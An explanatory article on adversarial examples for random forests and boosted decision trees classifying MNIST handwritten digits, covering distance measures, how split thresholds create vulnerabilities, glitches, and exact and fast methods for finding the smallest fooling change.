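# Adversarial examples for random forests on handwritten digits

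## What are random forests, MNIST digits and adversarial examples?

A random forest is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. It combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. A forest trained on images of handwritten digits classifies new ones with few mistakes. An adversarial example for such a forest is a digit image with a slight alteration that changes the forest's output but not the digit a person sees. Researchers first reported such images in 2013 for neural networks, the layered models that dominate image recognition. Work on trees followed a few years later, much of it using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images.

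### The MNIST images

*THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each showing one digit from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which a classifier receives as a list of 784 numbers, or features. Each number ranges from 0 for white background to 255 for black ink. The original scans, from the US standards institute NIST, were pure black and white. Grey values appeared when LeCun and colleagues shrank every digit to fit a box 20 pixels square, because the smoothing that keeps edges from looking jagged produces intermediate values. Census Bureau employees wrote some of the digits and high-school students wrote the rest, and no writer appears in both the training and test sets.

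Researchers usually divide the pixel values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. One grey level is then 1/255, or about 0.004. A change of 0.01 is about two and a half levels, and a change of 0.2 is 51 levels.

MNIST is an easy and widely used test. LeCun and colleagues list error rates ranging from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.23% for a committee of 35 neural networks, with one set of boosted trees at 1.53%. Because researchers had tuned classifiers on the same 10,000 test images for years, some doubted that these error rates still meant much. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) checked by reconstructing 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST had prepared but never distributed. One neural network misclassified 0.82% of the official test images and 1.08% of the recovered ones. The ranking of classifiers stayed mostly the same, so the published accuracies are slightly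 too high but still usable for comparison.

Handwritten digits are convenient for studying small changes because a good classifier gets nearly every unaltered image right. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) also chose digits because each pixel is a feature that can vary independently of the others, and because anyone can look at an altered image and judge it. They used only 2s and 6s, which left 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images for the task of telling the two apart.

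### Trees, forests and boosted trees

Suppose a decision tree classifies images as 2s or 6s. It might first test whether a certain pixel near the middle of the image is below 0.40, which is called the split threshold. An image with 0.38 at that pixel goes to the left branch, and an image with 0.41 goes to the right, where the tree tests another pixel. The path ends at a leaf, which gives the predicted digit.

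A training program chooses these questions. In the usual procedure, which *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes, the program considers the possible pixels and thresholds, scores how well each split separates the classes, keeps the best one and repeats the search on the two resulting parts of the data. It never revises an earlier choice.

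A single tree of this sort tends to fit its training data too closely. In *Random Decision Forests* (1995), Ho grew trees on 60,000 NIST digits until they classified every training image correctly, but they did markedly worse on new images. To fix this, Ho grew many trees, each on a random selection of the features, and averaged their answers. Accuracy on new digits then rose almost continuously as the number of trees grew. In *Shape Quantization and Recognition with Randomized Trees* (1997), Amit and Geman also used NIST digits, but their trees tested shape, such as whether a small local pattern of one type lies north of a pattern of another type. Results about trees that compare single pixels with fixed numbers may not carry over to these shape-based trees.

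The standard form of the random forest comes from Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*. Each tree gets its own training set, which the program draws at random, with replacement, from the original one. At each question the program considers only a small random group of features. Every finished tree then casts one vote. On a set of zip-code digits Breiman estimated the error of the individual trees at 20.6%, while the forest erred on 6.3%. (The forests in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, differ slightly: according to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, they average the probabilities that the trees assign to each class, where Breiman's count votes.)

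Breiman measures how decisive a forest's vote is by the margin, which is the share of trees that vote for the right class minus the largest share for any other class. If 62 of 100 trees vote "2" on an image of a 2 and 38 vote "6", the margin is 0.24, and thirteen trees would have to switch from "2" to "6" to change the forest's classification. The margin alone does not determine how large a change in the image would make thirteen trees switch.

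Boosted trees come about one after another. The training program grows a tree, works out where the model so far is still wrong, and grows the next tree to correct it. The leaves hold scores instead of votes, and the model adds them up. In the notation of Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, which presents a common program for the purpose, the output for an image $x$ is

$$f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_K(x),$$

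where $f_k(x)$ is the score in the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree number $k$. With two classes the sign of the total decides. If three trees give +0.8, −0.3 and +0.1, the total is +0.6 and the answer is the positive class, say "2".

A forest's vote can also be written as a sum. If each leaf holds +1 for "2" and −1 for "6", the sign of the sum is the majority vote. Kantchelian and colleagues call this sum the signed margin and use it to treat both kinds of tree ensemble with one method. They trained two very different models, a forest of 80 trees with up to 22 questions on a path and a boosted model of 1,000 trees with at most four.

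### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

The textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* defines an adversarial example as an input with small, intentional changes that cause a model to make a false prediction. To make "small" exact, write $c(x)$ for the classifier's answer on an image $x$, and $d(x, x')$ for the distance between that image and an altered version $x'$. The minimal perturbation is then the solution of a problem that Kantchelian and colleagues state as

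$$\text{minimise } d(x, x') \text{ over all images } x' \text{, subject to } c(x') \neq c(x).$$

The formula for the minimal perturbation does not account for how a person would read the altered image. Any classifier that gives more than one answer has a minimal perturbation on every image, and for a very good classifier, the smallest change that turns its "2" into a "6" might draw a real 6. The altered image counts as an adversarial example only if a person would still read the original digit. This is why the size of the minimal perturbation matters, and why researchers start from images that the classifier gets right.

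The size of a change depends on the choice of $d$, and four measures are common. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that differ. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest absolute difference at any one pixel.

Take an image in which one pixel becomes 3 grey levels darker and another 4 levels lighter. Two pixels differ, so ℓ0 is 2. The total change is 3 + 4 = 7 levels, the straight-line distance is √(9 + 16) = 5 levels, and the largest single change is 4 levels. On the 0 to 1 scale the last three shrink by a factor of 255, while ℓ0, being a count, stays as it is. Two other changes make a useful comparison:

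| Change to the image (pixels from 0 to 1) | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel 3 levels darker, one 4 levels lighter | 2 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| One pixel from white to black | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 784 pixels changed by one level | 784 | 3.07 | 0.110 | 0.004 |

The single black dot is the smallest of the three changes under ℓ0 but by far the largest under ℓ∞. So a claim that a classifier withstands small changes means little unless we know which measure it uses.

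Yadav and Bottou's reconstruction of the MNIST training digits shows that errors of a few grey levels normally matter little. In most of their copies, the largest error at any pixel is one level, and no error exceeds three. The median ℓ2 distance from copy to original is 8.7 levels, or 0.034 on the 0 to 1 scale. A neural network trained on the copies misclassified 0.81% of the official test images, compared with 0.82% for one trained on the originals. But the copying errors are accidental and may never include the most damaging change of a given size, which is what the minimal perturbation concerns.

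Breiman describes random forests as relatively robust to outliers and noise, but this differs from robustness to adversarial examples because noise is not chosen to cause errors. A classifier is non-robust in the adversarial sense when some small change to an input changes its answer. It can still be highly accurate, because accuracy on a test set depends only on the test images and not on the images close to them.

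The minimal perturbation can be hard to find, and some methods only give bounds on it. An attack searches for an adversarial example. If it finds one at distance 0.02, the minimal perturbation is at most 0.02, which is an upper bound. If it finds none, one may still exist. A verifier tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within some distance. A proof for distance 0.01 means that the minimal perturbation is larger than 0.01, which is a lower bound. If the verifier fails to complete a proof, an adversarial example may or may not exist within that distance. An exact method finds the minimal perturbation itself but usually takes much more computing time. Kantchelian and colleagues devised both an exact method and a fast approximate attack for tree ensembles. Chen and colleagues ran the exact method alongside a general attack that uses only the model's outputs.

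### The discovery in neural networks, and the hope for trees

People tried to evade classifiers before the term "adversarial examples" existed. Spammers reword their messages to get through filters, and Kantchelian and colleagues cite research from 2004 onwards on evading linear and similar classifiers. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they found that neural networks with excellent results on ordinary images failed on images that looked the same to a person.

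They chose a wrong label and looked for the change with the smallest ℓ2 length that would make the network give that label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. An exact solution is impractical for most networks, so they approximated it with an optimisation program that follows the gradient towards the wrong label. The gradient is the list of slopes that measure how fast the network's error grows or shrinks as each pixel gets a little darker. In the terms of the previous section, this method is an attack, and the distances it gives are upper bounds.

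One of Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST networks had a test error of 1.54%. Adversarial changes with a root mean square of 0.065 per pixel (about 17 grey levels, or an ℓ2 distance of about 1.8) made it misread every training image. Larger random noise, at 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors in the same network. They concluded that adversarial examples lie in small pockets that random sampling around an image is unlikely to hit.

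Three of the classifiers in that experiment were simple linear models with no hidden layers, and they also failed, at average changes between 0.062 and 0.14. Even so, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) noted that many readers saw the results as "a flaw in deep networks in particular". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as an input to a neural network.

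If adversarial examples were a problem specific to neural networks, a different kind of model might avoid them, and decision trees were a natural candidate. Chen and colleagues write that trees are non-smooth, have no usable gradient and are sometimes interpretable, which "might lead to the belief" that they are more robust, though this wording doesn't show how widely the belief was held. A tree's output stays constant while a pixel moves between two thresholds and then jumps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. The theory of the time also suggested that trees might be more robust. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed the weakness of neural networks to their being close to linear in the neighbourhood of an image, whereas tree ensembles are highly non-linear.

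Missing gradients, readable trees and voting do not protect random forests from adversarial examples. Without gradients, an attacker loses one way of searching for adversarial examples, but the examples still exist. The chapter *Adversarial Examples* describes how an attacker can query the model, use its answers to train a substitute that has gradients, and attack the substitute. This also works against decision trees. Readability is a weak defence because a person who can read a threshold also knows which value to cross, and only single trees are readable. Nobody can understand an ensemble of hundreds of trees by inspecting it, as scikit-learn says of boosted models. Voting does not guarantee safety either, because the same altered image may mislead most of the trees. On the MNIST digits, both random forests and boosted trees were vulnerable, contrary to expectation.

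## How can a slightly brighter pixel change a forest's answer?

Because a decision tree only checks which side of a split threshold a pixel's value falls on, most small changes to an image have no effect on it, and the few that do can have a large one. (Many programs display MNIST digits white on black, so that more ink looks brighter.)

### Flat regions and sudden steps

A leaf box is the set of images that reach one leaf. The questions on the path to that leaf set a lower limit, an upper limit or both on some pixels and leave the rest free. In the forest of Kantchelian and colleagues, a path has at most 22 questions, so a leaf box restricts at most 22 of the 784 pixels.

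Every image lies in one leaf box for each tree in the ensemble. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, work with the overlap of these boxes, which is itself a box. If $B_k(x)$ is the leaf box that an image $x$ reaches in tree number $k$, and $F$ is the output of the whole ensemble of $K$ trees, then

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in } B_1(x) \cap B_2(x) \cap \dots \cap B_K(x).$$

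While the altered image $x'$ stays inside the overlap, it reaches the same leaf in every tree, so the output stays the same. When a pixel's value crosses an edge of the overlap, the image moves to a new leaf in at least one tree. Each such tree switches its vote only if its new leaf holds the other answer.

Boosted trees have the same flat regions, but the size of the jumps between them varies. In the earlier example, the leaf scores were +0.8, −0.3 and +0.1. If one pixel crosses a threshold in the first tree and the image lands in a leaf with a score of −0.2, the total falls from +0.6 to −0.4, and the class changes even though the other two trees give the same scores as before.

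An image in the middle of a wide flat region is safe from small changes, so flat regions are not a weakness in themselves. The image's distance from the nearest steps, and the number of trees that change their answer there, probably matter more. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), which covers classifiers for cybersecurity data, attributes XGBoost's weakness against random search to its piecewise-constant structure. (Random search tries random changes and keeps those that lower the score of the right class.) But a random forest is also piecewise constant, and in the same experiments the forest was already moderately robust on a phishing dataset.

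### An example with five trees

Take a forest of five trees that tells 4s from 9s, with one question in each tree. The trees use three pixels, whose values in the original image are a = 0, b = 133 and c = 230. The table gives each tree's vote on the original and on two altered versions.

| The tree votes "4" if | Original | a = 3, b = 127 | c = 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a is below 2.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
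| b is above 127.5 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| c is above 127.5 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| c is above 102.5 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| c is above 240.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Forest's answer | "4", by 4 to 1 | "9", by 3 to 2 | "9", by 3 to 2 |

In the first altered version, a rises by 3 levels and b falls by 6. This change has an ℓ0 size of 2, an ℓ1 size of 9/255 (0.035), an ℓ2 size of √45/255 (0.026) and an ℓ∞ size of 6/255 (0.024).

No change with a smaller ℓ∞ size works. The answer "9" needs three votes and has one already, so at least two of the first four trees have to switch. Suppose that no pixel may move by more than 5 levels. Then a can rise past 2.5, which switches the first tree. But b can fall only to 128, still above its threshold, and c stays between 225 and 235, where none of the last three trees changes its vote. That leaves "4" ahead by 3 to 2. (If pixels could take fractional values, b would need to fall only to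 127.5, and the minimum would be 5.5 levels.)

The same change is also the smallest under ℓ1 and ℓ2, but not under ℓ0, because lowering c alone from 230 to 102 switches two trees and changes the answer with a single pixel. That pixel has to move by 128 levels, about half the brightness scale. The direction of each change also matters. Raising all three pixels by 6 levels, as brightening the whole image would do, switches only the first tree.

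The thresholds divide the possible images into boxes. Pixels a and b have one threshold each, which gives two ranges apiece, and c has three thresholds, which gives four. This makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 boxes, and "4" wins in eight of them. In the original image, a is below 2.5, b is above 127.5 and c is between 127.5 and 240.5. Crossing any one of these thresholds leaves "4" with at least three votes. To reach a box where "9" wins, a change must either cross thresholds in at least two pixels or lower c past two thresholds. Someone who tested a and b separately would therefore find no weakness, whatever values they tried.

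Real trees apply more than one test, and crossing a threshold near the top of a tree sends the image to a branch with different tests on different pixels. Two changes together can therefore have a different effect from each one alone. The same principle still applies, though. In a forest the size of Kantchelian and colleagues', an image faces as many as 80 × 22 = 1,760 thresholds, and only a few need to be close to its pixel values for a small change to alter the forest's answer.

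### Where training puts the thresholds

Ordinary training does little to keep thresholds away from the images. The thesis *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes the usual search. For one pixel, the program sorts the training images that have reached the question by their value at that pixel. Any threshold between two neighbouring values $v_k$ and $v_{k+1}$ divides these images in the same way, so the program tries only the midpoint,

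$$\frac{v_k + v_{k+1}}{2}.$$

The training algorithm scores each midpoint by how well it separates the classes. A common measure is the Gini index, which for two classes with shares $p$ and $1-p$ equals $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 when only one class is present. The score of a split is the index before the split minus the average index of the two parts, weighted by the number of images in each.

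For example, suppose five 4s and five 9s reach a question, and the program compares two pixels. At the first pixel, every 4 has the value 0 and every 9 has the value 5. Splitting at the midpoint, 2.5, gives two pure parts and a score of 0.5. At the second pixel, all the 4s and one of the 9s have the value 20, and the other four 9s have the value 235. The midpoint is 127.5. One part holds five 4s and one 9, with an index of 2 × 5/6 × 1/6 = 0.28, and the other part is pure. The score is 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.33.

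The program chooses the first pixel, which puts all ten images 2.5 levels from the cut. The second pixel would have put them 107.5 levels away but misplaced one. The score depends only on which side of the cut each image falls, so distance doesn't affect it.

Chen and colleagues give a similar example with ten points in a plane. The split that ordinary training selects classifies 80% of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that small shifts could reduce its accuracy to zero. Another split classifies 70% correctly, even after the same shifts.

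The midpoint rule gives some protection because it puts the cut as far as possible from the two nearest training values. *Understanding Random Forests* calls it a good enough heuristic on most problems. But the rule can't widen the gap between those values. If the pixel is 0 in some training images and 1 in others, the midpoint is 0.5, half a grey level from both. Large training sets make such narrow gaps more likely because more of the 256 possible values occur.

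Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) report in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that more than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. One might therefore expect trees to split just above zero, between blank paper and the faintest ink.

Andriushchenko and Hein's histograms of split thresholds confirm this for boosted trees. They trained one model to tell 2s from 6s and another to tell 1s from 5s. In the naturally trained models almost all thresholds lie very close to 0 or very close to 1, so the trees cut just below full ink as well as just above blank paper. The 2-6 model had 79 trees with at most four questions on a path, and it misclassified only 0.4% of the test images. (Robust training, the subject of a later section, moved most of the cuts to between 0.3 and 0.7.)

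In such a model, many blank pixels are like pixel a in the example, a few levels below a threshold. Pixels like b, which is mid-grey and has a threshold in the middle of the scale, are rarer. But a histogram of all thresholds doesn't show how many of them lie on a given image's path through the trees, or how many trees would change their answer if the image crossed those thresholds.

The histograms also don't cover random forests. Forests usually choose their cuts by the same kind of score, so a similar pattern is likely. Their deeper trees may differ, because only a few training images are left far down a tree and the gaps between their pixel values can be wide.

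### Why more trees need not help

Voting corrects errors that different trees make for different reasons. Adversarial changes are harder to outvote because one altered pixel affects every tree that tests it. In the five-tree example, three trees test c, and lowering it takes two votes away from "4" at once. Under ℓ∞, the attack doesn't require trees to share pixels. Changing all 784 pixels by 6 levels has the same ℓ∞ size as changing one pixel by 6 levels, so an attacker can push each tree across its own nearest threshold without increasing the size of the change.

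In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) needed trees whose thresholds on any shared feature lie more than $2k$ apart, where $k$ is the largest change the attacker may make. In forests trained with scikit-learn on four datasets, including two-class versions of MNIST and of the clothing images Fashion-MNIST, every pair of trees failed this condition. The trees overlapped this much even though the random sampling in training is supposed to make them varied.

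They attribute this to a few important features that recur throughout the forest, often with identical thresholds. But the condition is strict, because a single close pair of thresholds anywhere in two trees breaks it. The result shows that trees in a forest test the same pixels at nearby thresholds, but not that they fail on the same altered images.

Close thresholds can even protect an ensemble. Calzavara and colleagues give an example of three trees that compare the same feature with 10, 12 and 17. The feature's value is 11, all three trees are right, and the attacker may change the value by up to 2. Lowering it to 10 fools the first tree, and raising it above 12 fools the second, but no value fools both. The third threshold is out of reach, so the right answer always gets at least two of the three votes.

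This protection depends on having thresholds on both sides of the pixel's value. Most pixels in an MNIST image are either blank or fully inked, so their values can move in only one direction. If several trees split on the same blank pixel at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 levels, raising it to 3 crosses all of those thresholds. Some of the trees may still give the right answer in their new leaves, but the attacker doesn't have to choose which thresholds to cross.

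Training each tree on different pixels helps against attacks that change only a few pixels. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) divide the features at random into $2b+1$ groups and train one tree on each group. An attacker who changes $b$ features can then affect at most $b$ trees, which leaves at least $b+1$ unaffected. With five trees and $b=2$, for instance, at least three trees keep their answers.

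This protects the forest's answer only if enough of the unaffected trees were right to begin with, which is harder to achieve with smaller groups of pixels. Splitting the MNIST pixels into five groups would leave only about 157 in each. The guarantee also covers only attacks that alter a limited number of pixels, so an attacker who may change every pixel by a few brightness levels can still affect all the trees.

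*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives some direct evidence that dissimilar trees fail on different inputs. It studies a Rashomon set, a collection of trees that are all nearly as accurate as the best one. The experimenters used the method of Kantchelian and colleagues to alter inputs so that they fooled the best tree, then ran the other trees on these inputs. Trees that differed more from the best one tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation between difference and accuracy was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four. None of the datasets contained digits, and the attack targeted one tree, whereas an attack on a forest can target the majority vote directly.

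### Glitches

The output has to jump wherever one class changes to another. A jump that immediately reverses is more suspicious. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call this a glitch. In their example, a university admissions program rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

More exactly, a glitch consists of three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ in a single feature, with $x$ in the middle, where the output at $x$ is either lower than at both neighbours or higher than at both. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps divided by the distance between the outer points:

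$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\ |f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{|x^+ - x^-|}.$$

In a tree ensemble, a glitch requires one threshold between $x^-$ and $x$ and another between $x$ and $x^+$. A single tree that tests the same feature twice can produce both the jump and the return, so Chandra and colleagues' statement that the thresholds must belong to two different trees seems too strong. Their proof requires only two thresholds. Adding trees does, however, create more places where glitches can occur. Chandra and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

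Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every model they examined. One was an XGBoost model that estimates whether a breast lump is malignant. With everything else fixed, as a measure of dents in the cell outlines rose from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, the model's output fell from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rose back up to 0.71. Three oncologists confirmed that this made no medical sense. The example is somewhat artificial, though, because one of the fixed measurements is a standard error of −0.6, and a standard error can't be negative. They suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not yet tested this.

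Near real data, glitches were less common than ordinary changes of answer. A verifier checked the area around each of 2,200 test points from one benchmark and flagged 258 cases where a small change could alter the answer. The search for glitches found 34 near the same points. Two larger models, with 1,000 trees each, are named only "binary" and are probably classifiers for MNIST 2-6. In the naturally trained one, 249 of 357 features had a glitch somewhere, but the search found none within 0.004 (about one grey level) of the sampled test points. The verifier flagged 2,352 possible changes of answer within that distance.

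Chandra and colleagues call nearly all of those 2,352 cases expected, because training examples of both classes lie just as close. It would be very surprising if a 2 and a 6 were both within about one grey level of the same image at every pixel, so either these are not digit images or the classification of these cases is wrong.

For an adversarial example, the forest's answer has to change only once and doesn't have to change back. The five-tree forest has no glitches, because its votes for "4" can only fall as a rises and can only grow as b or c rises. A change of 6 grey levels still turns its "4" into a "9".

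## How is the smallest change that fools a tree ensemble found?

The thresholds in the five-tree forest create only 16 boxes, few enough to check by hand for the smallest change. The boosted model of Kantchelian and colleagues has 1,000 trees with up to 16 leaves each, so there are up to 16¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to pick one leaf from every tree. Most of these combinations are impossible because the leaf boxes don't overlap, but far too many remain to list. The methods below avoid listing them in different ways, and some find the smallest change itself while others give only a bound on it.

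### Why estimated gradients fail

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradient can try to estimate it, usually by changing one pixel slightly and dividing the change in the model's score by the size of the step. In the five-tree forest, pixel b has the value 133 and its threshold is 127.5. Lowering b by one level leaves all five votes the same, so the estimated slope is zero, as it is for a and c. Lowering b by 6 levels would reveal the threshold, but the attacker doesn't know in advance how large a step to take.

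This can make a fragile model look robust. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* tested ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes in this way, on a phishing dataset. Each model's score was its accuracy averaged over changes of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. XGBoost scored 0.980 under ZOO, almost the same as its accuracy of 0.981 on unaltered data, but only 0.362 under random search. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not help.

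ZOO did slightly better against the random forest, whose score fell to 0.915 from an accuracy of 0.977. The paper attributes this to the smoother boundaries that averaging produces. A forest's output is still flat between thresholds, but it probably has more and smaller steps, so a slight change to the input is more likely to cross one.

### Why no known method is always fast

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete by showing that a fast method for tree ensembles would also solve 3-SAT, a logic problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables with "or", such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$ or $x_2$". The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. No known method does this quickly for all formulas.

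The proof turns each clause into a tree. A pixel above 0.5 stands for "true" and any other value for "false". The example clause fails only when $x_0$ is false, $x_1$ is true and $x_2$ is false, so exactly one path through its tree leads to failure. If the formula has 13 clauses, the leaf at the end of that path holds −13 and all the other leaves hold +1.

The 13 trees add up to +13 when every clause is true, and to at most 12 − 13 = −1 when at least one is false. An image with a positive total therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Anyone can check a proposed image quickly by running it through the trees, which is the other requirement for NP-completeness.

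In this construction, it is hard to find any image that gets the other answer, even a distant one. For a trained digit classifier this is trivial, because a real 6 will do. The proof concerns the worst possible ensemble, so it doesn't show how hard trained forests are to attack. Kantchelian and colleagues note that trained ensembles may be easy to attack in practice.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, describe more precisely where the difficulty comes from. For $K$ trees with at most $n$ leaves each and $d$ features, an exact answer takes time of order

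$$\min\{\,n^K,\ (2Kn)^d\,\}.$$

The problem is therefore manageable with very few trees or very few features. A digit classifier usually has hundreds of trees and 784 features.

### The exact method

Kantchelian and colleagues find the smallest change by writing the problem as a mixed-integer program. This kind of program minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. A general-purpose solver then solves it.

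Their example is a single tree with two features. It first tests whether $x_0$ is below 2. If so, it tests whether $x_0$ is below 1 and outputs −2 if it is and +1 if it isn't. Otherwise, it tests whether $x_1$ is below 1 and outputs −1 if it is and +2 if it isn't. The original input is $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = 3$, so the output is −2. The task is to find the nearest input whose output is at least 0.

Each question gets a predicate variable, which is 1 if the altered input answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Call them $p_0$ for "$x_0 < 2$", $p_1$ for "$x_0 < 1$" and $p_2$ for "$x_1 < 1$". A number below 1 is also below 2, so the program needs the constraint

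$$p_1 \le p_0.$$

Each leaf gets a variable as well, $l_1$ to $l_4$, which is 1 for the leaf that the altered input reaches and 0 for the others. Further constraints make the leaves agree with the answers:

$$l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 = 1, \qquad l_1 + l_2 = p_0 = 1 - (l_3 + l_4),$$

$$l_1 \le p_1 \le 1 - l_2, \qquad l_3 \le p_2 \le 1 - l_4.$$

The first equation selects one leaf, and the second places it in the half of the tree that matches the answer at the root. The two lower questions have inequalities because the input may not reach them. For instance, if $p_0 = 1$ and $p_1 = 0$, then $l_3$, $l_4$ and $l_1$ must be 0, which leaves $l_2 = 1$.

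The mislabelling constraint requires the output to change sign:

$$-2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 \ge 0.$$

The last part is the distance. Once the answers to all the questions are fixed, each feature lies between two known thresholds. The cheapest choice is to leave the feature alone if its original value already lies there, and otherwise to move it to the nearest edge. The distance can therefore take only a limited number of values, and the program can write it as a weighted sum of predicate variables. For the squared ℓ2 distance, the sum is

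$$4 - 3p_0 - p_1 + 4p_2.$$

The first three terms sum to 0 if $x_0$ stays at 0, 1 if it moves to 1, and 4 if it moves to 2. The last term adds 4 if $x_1$ moves from 3 to below 1. For ℓ0, the expression is $1 - p_1 + p_2$.

| Leaf | Output | $p_0, p_1, p_2$ | Nearest input | Squared ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1, 1, 0 | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | (2, just below 1) | 8 | 2 |
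| 4 | +2 | 0, 0, 0 | (2, 3) | 4 | 1 |

Leaves 2 and 4 satisfy the mislabelling constraint, and leaf 2 is closer, so the smallest change under ℓ2 raises $x_0$ from 0 to 1. Under ℓ0 the two leaves tie. (The caption to the drawing of this tree gives leaf 3 as +1 while the constraint uses −1, but the solution is the same either way.)

For the ℓ∞ distance, the program minimises an extra variable, $b$, which must be at least as large as the change to every feature. Here the constraints are $2 - p_0 - p_1 \le b$ and $2p_2 \le b$.

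In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, but trees that test the same condition share a predicate variable. The ordering constraints also link all tests on the same pixel across trees, so the solver can't choose a combination of leaves that no single image could reach. The mislabelling constraint applies to the sum of all the trees' outputs.

The program grows in proportion to the size of the ensemble, but the solving time can grow much faster because the solver uses branch and bound. It first lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on the distance. Then it fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, repeats the calculation for each case, and drops any case whose bound is worse than the best solution found so far.

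Stopping after the first, fractional step is a poor shortcut. When Chen and colleagues tried it on a naturally trained boosted model for MNIST 2-6, the average bound was only 28% of the true minimum, and the calculation still took about half as long as the exact one. The full search, however, is too slow for some models. On one boosted model trained to resist attacks, Kantchelian and colleagues found that the solver had not finished after a day. They instead gave it a good starting solution from a fast attack and reported the best result after an hour, which is only an upper bound on the smallest change.

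### Attacking a single tree

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes a simple attack on a single decision tree. The attack starts at the leaf the image reaches and moves up to the question just above it. If the other branch of that question contains a leaf that predicts a different digit, the attack changes the pixels tested on the path to that leaf so that the image reaches it. If not, the attack moves up another question and repeats the search.

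The attack is not designed to minimise the change, and a leaf that is close in the tree can be far away in pixel values. Suppose an image is 100 grey levels from the threshold just above its leaf and 3 levels from the threshold at the root, and crossing either one changes the answer. The attack tries the threshold just above the leaf first, so it makes the 100-level change.

In Papernot and colleagues' tests on MNIST, the tree attack's changes were still small, with an average ℓ1 size of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the changes used against a neural network and two linear classifiers. They chose the size of the other changes themselves and could not adjust the tree attack to match, so the comparison doesn't show that the tree was more fragile.

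For a single tree, however, the exact minimum is easy to compute. Chen and colleagues measure the distance from the image to each leaf box and take the smallest distance among the leaves with a different answer. If a box allows values between $l_t$ and $r_t$ for pixel $t$, the change needed at that pixel is

$$\epsilon_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x_t \text{ is between } l_t \text{ and } r_t,\\ x_t - r_t & \text{if } x_t \text{ is too high},\\ l_t - x_t & \text{if } x_t \text{ is too low.}\end{cases}$$

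The ℓ∞ distance to the box is the largest of these changes. In the two-feature tree above, the four boxes lie at ℓ∞ distances of 0, 1, 2 and 2 from the original input, and leaf 2 is again the answer. This takes time proportional to the number of questions in the tree.

The same calculation doesn't work for an ensemble because different trees can require conflicting changes. Reaching the nearest box with the wrong answer may require darkening a pixel in one tree and lightening the same pixel in another.

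### Fast attacks on whole ensembles

Kantchelian and colleagues' fast attack is designed to change as few pixels as possible. At each step, it makes the single-pixel change that moves the ensemble's total furthest towards the other class. It repeats this until the ensemble's prediction changes.

Symbolic prediction is faster than trying every possible value of every pixel on the whole ensemble. It follows a partly specified image, which starts with no pixel changed, through each tree. At each question the program explores both branches, but it abandons any path that would require changing two different pixels. At each leaf it reaches, it records which pixel has to change, the range of values that pixel may take, and how much the tree's output would differ. Adding these records up over all the trees gives the best single-pixel change, and the program visits no question more than once per step.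 If $s$ is the total number of questions in the ensemble, a step takes time of order $s \log s$, while trying every value takes time of order $s$ multiplied by the number of trees and a logarithm.

In the five-tree forest, this attack would immediately find the single-pixel change to c, which is the smallest under ℓ0 but far from the smallest under ℓ∞. It can also fail to find the ℓ0 minimum, because it tries changes one at a time and can miss two that only work together.

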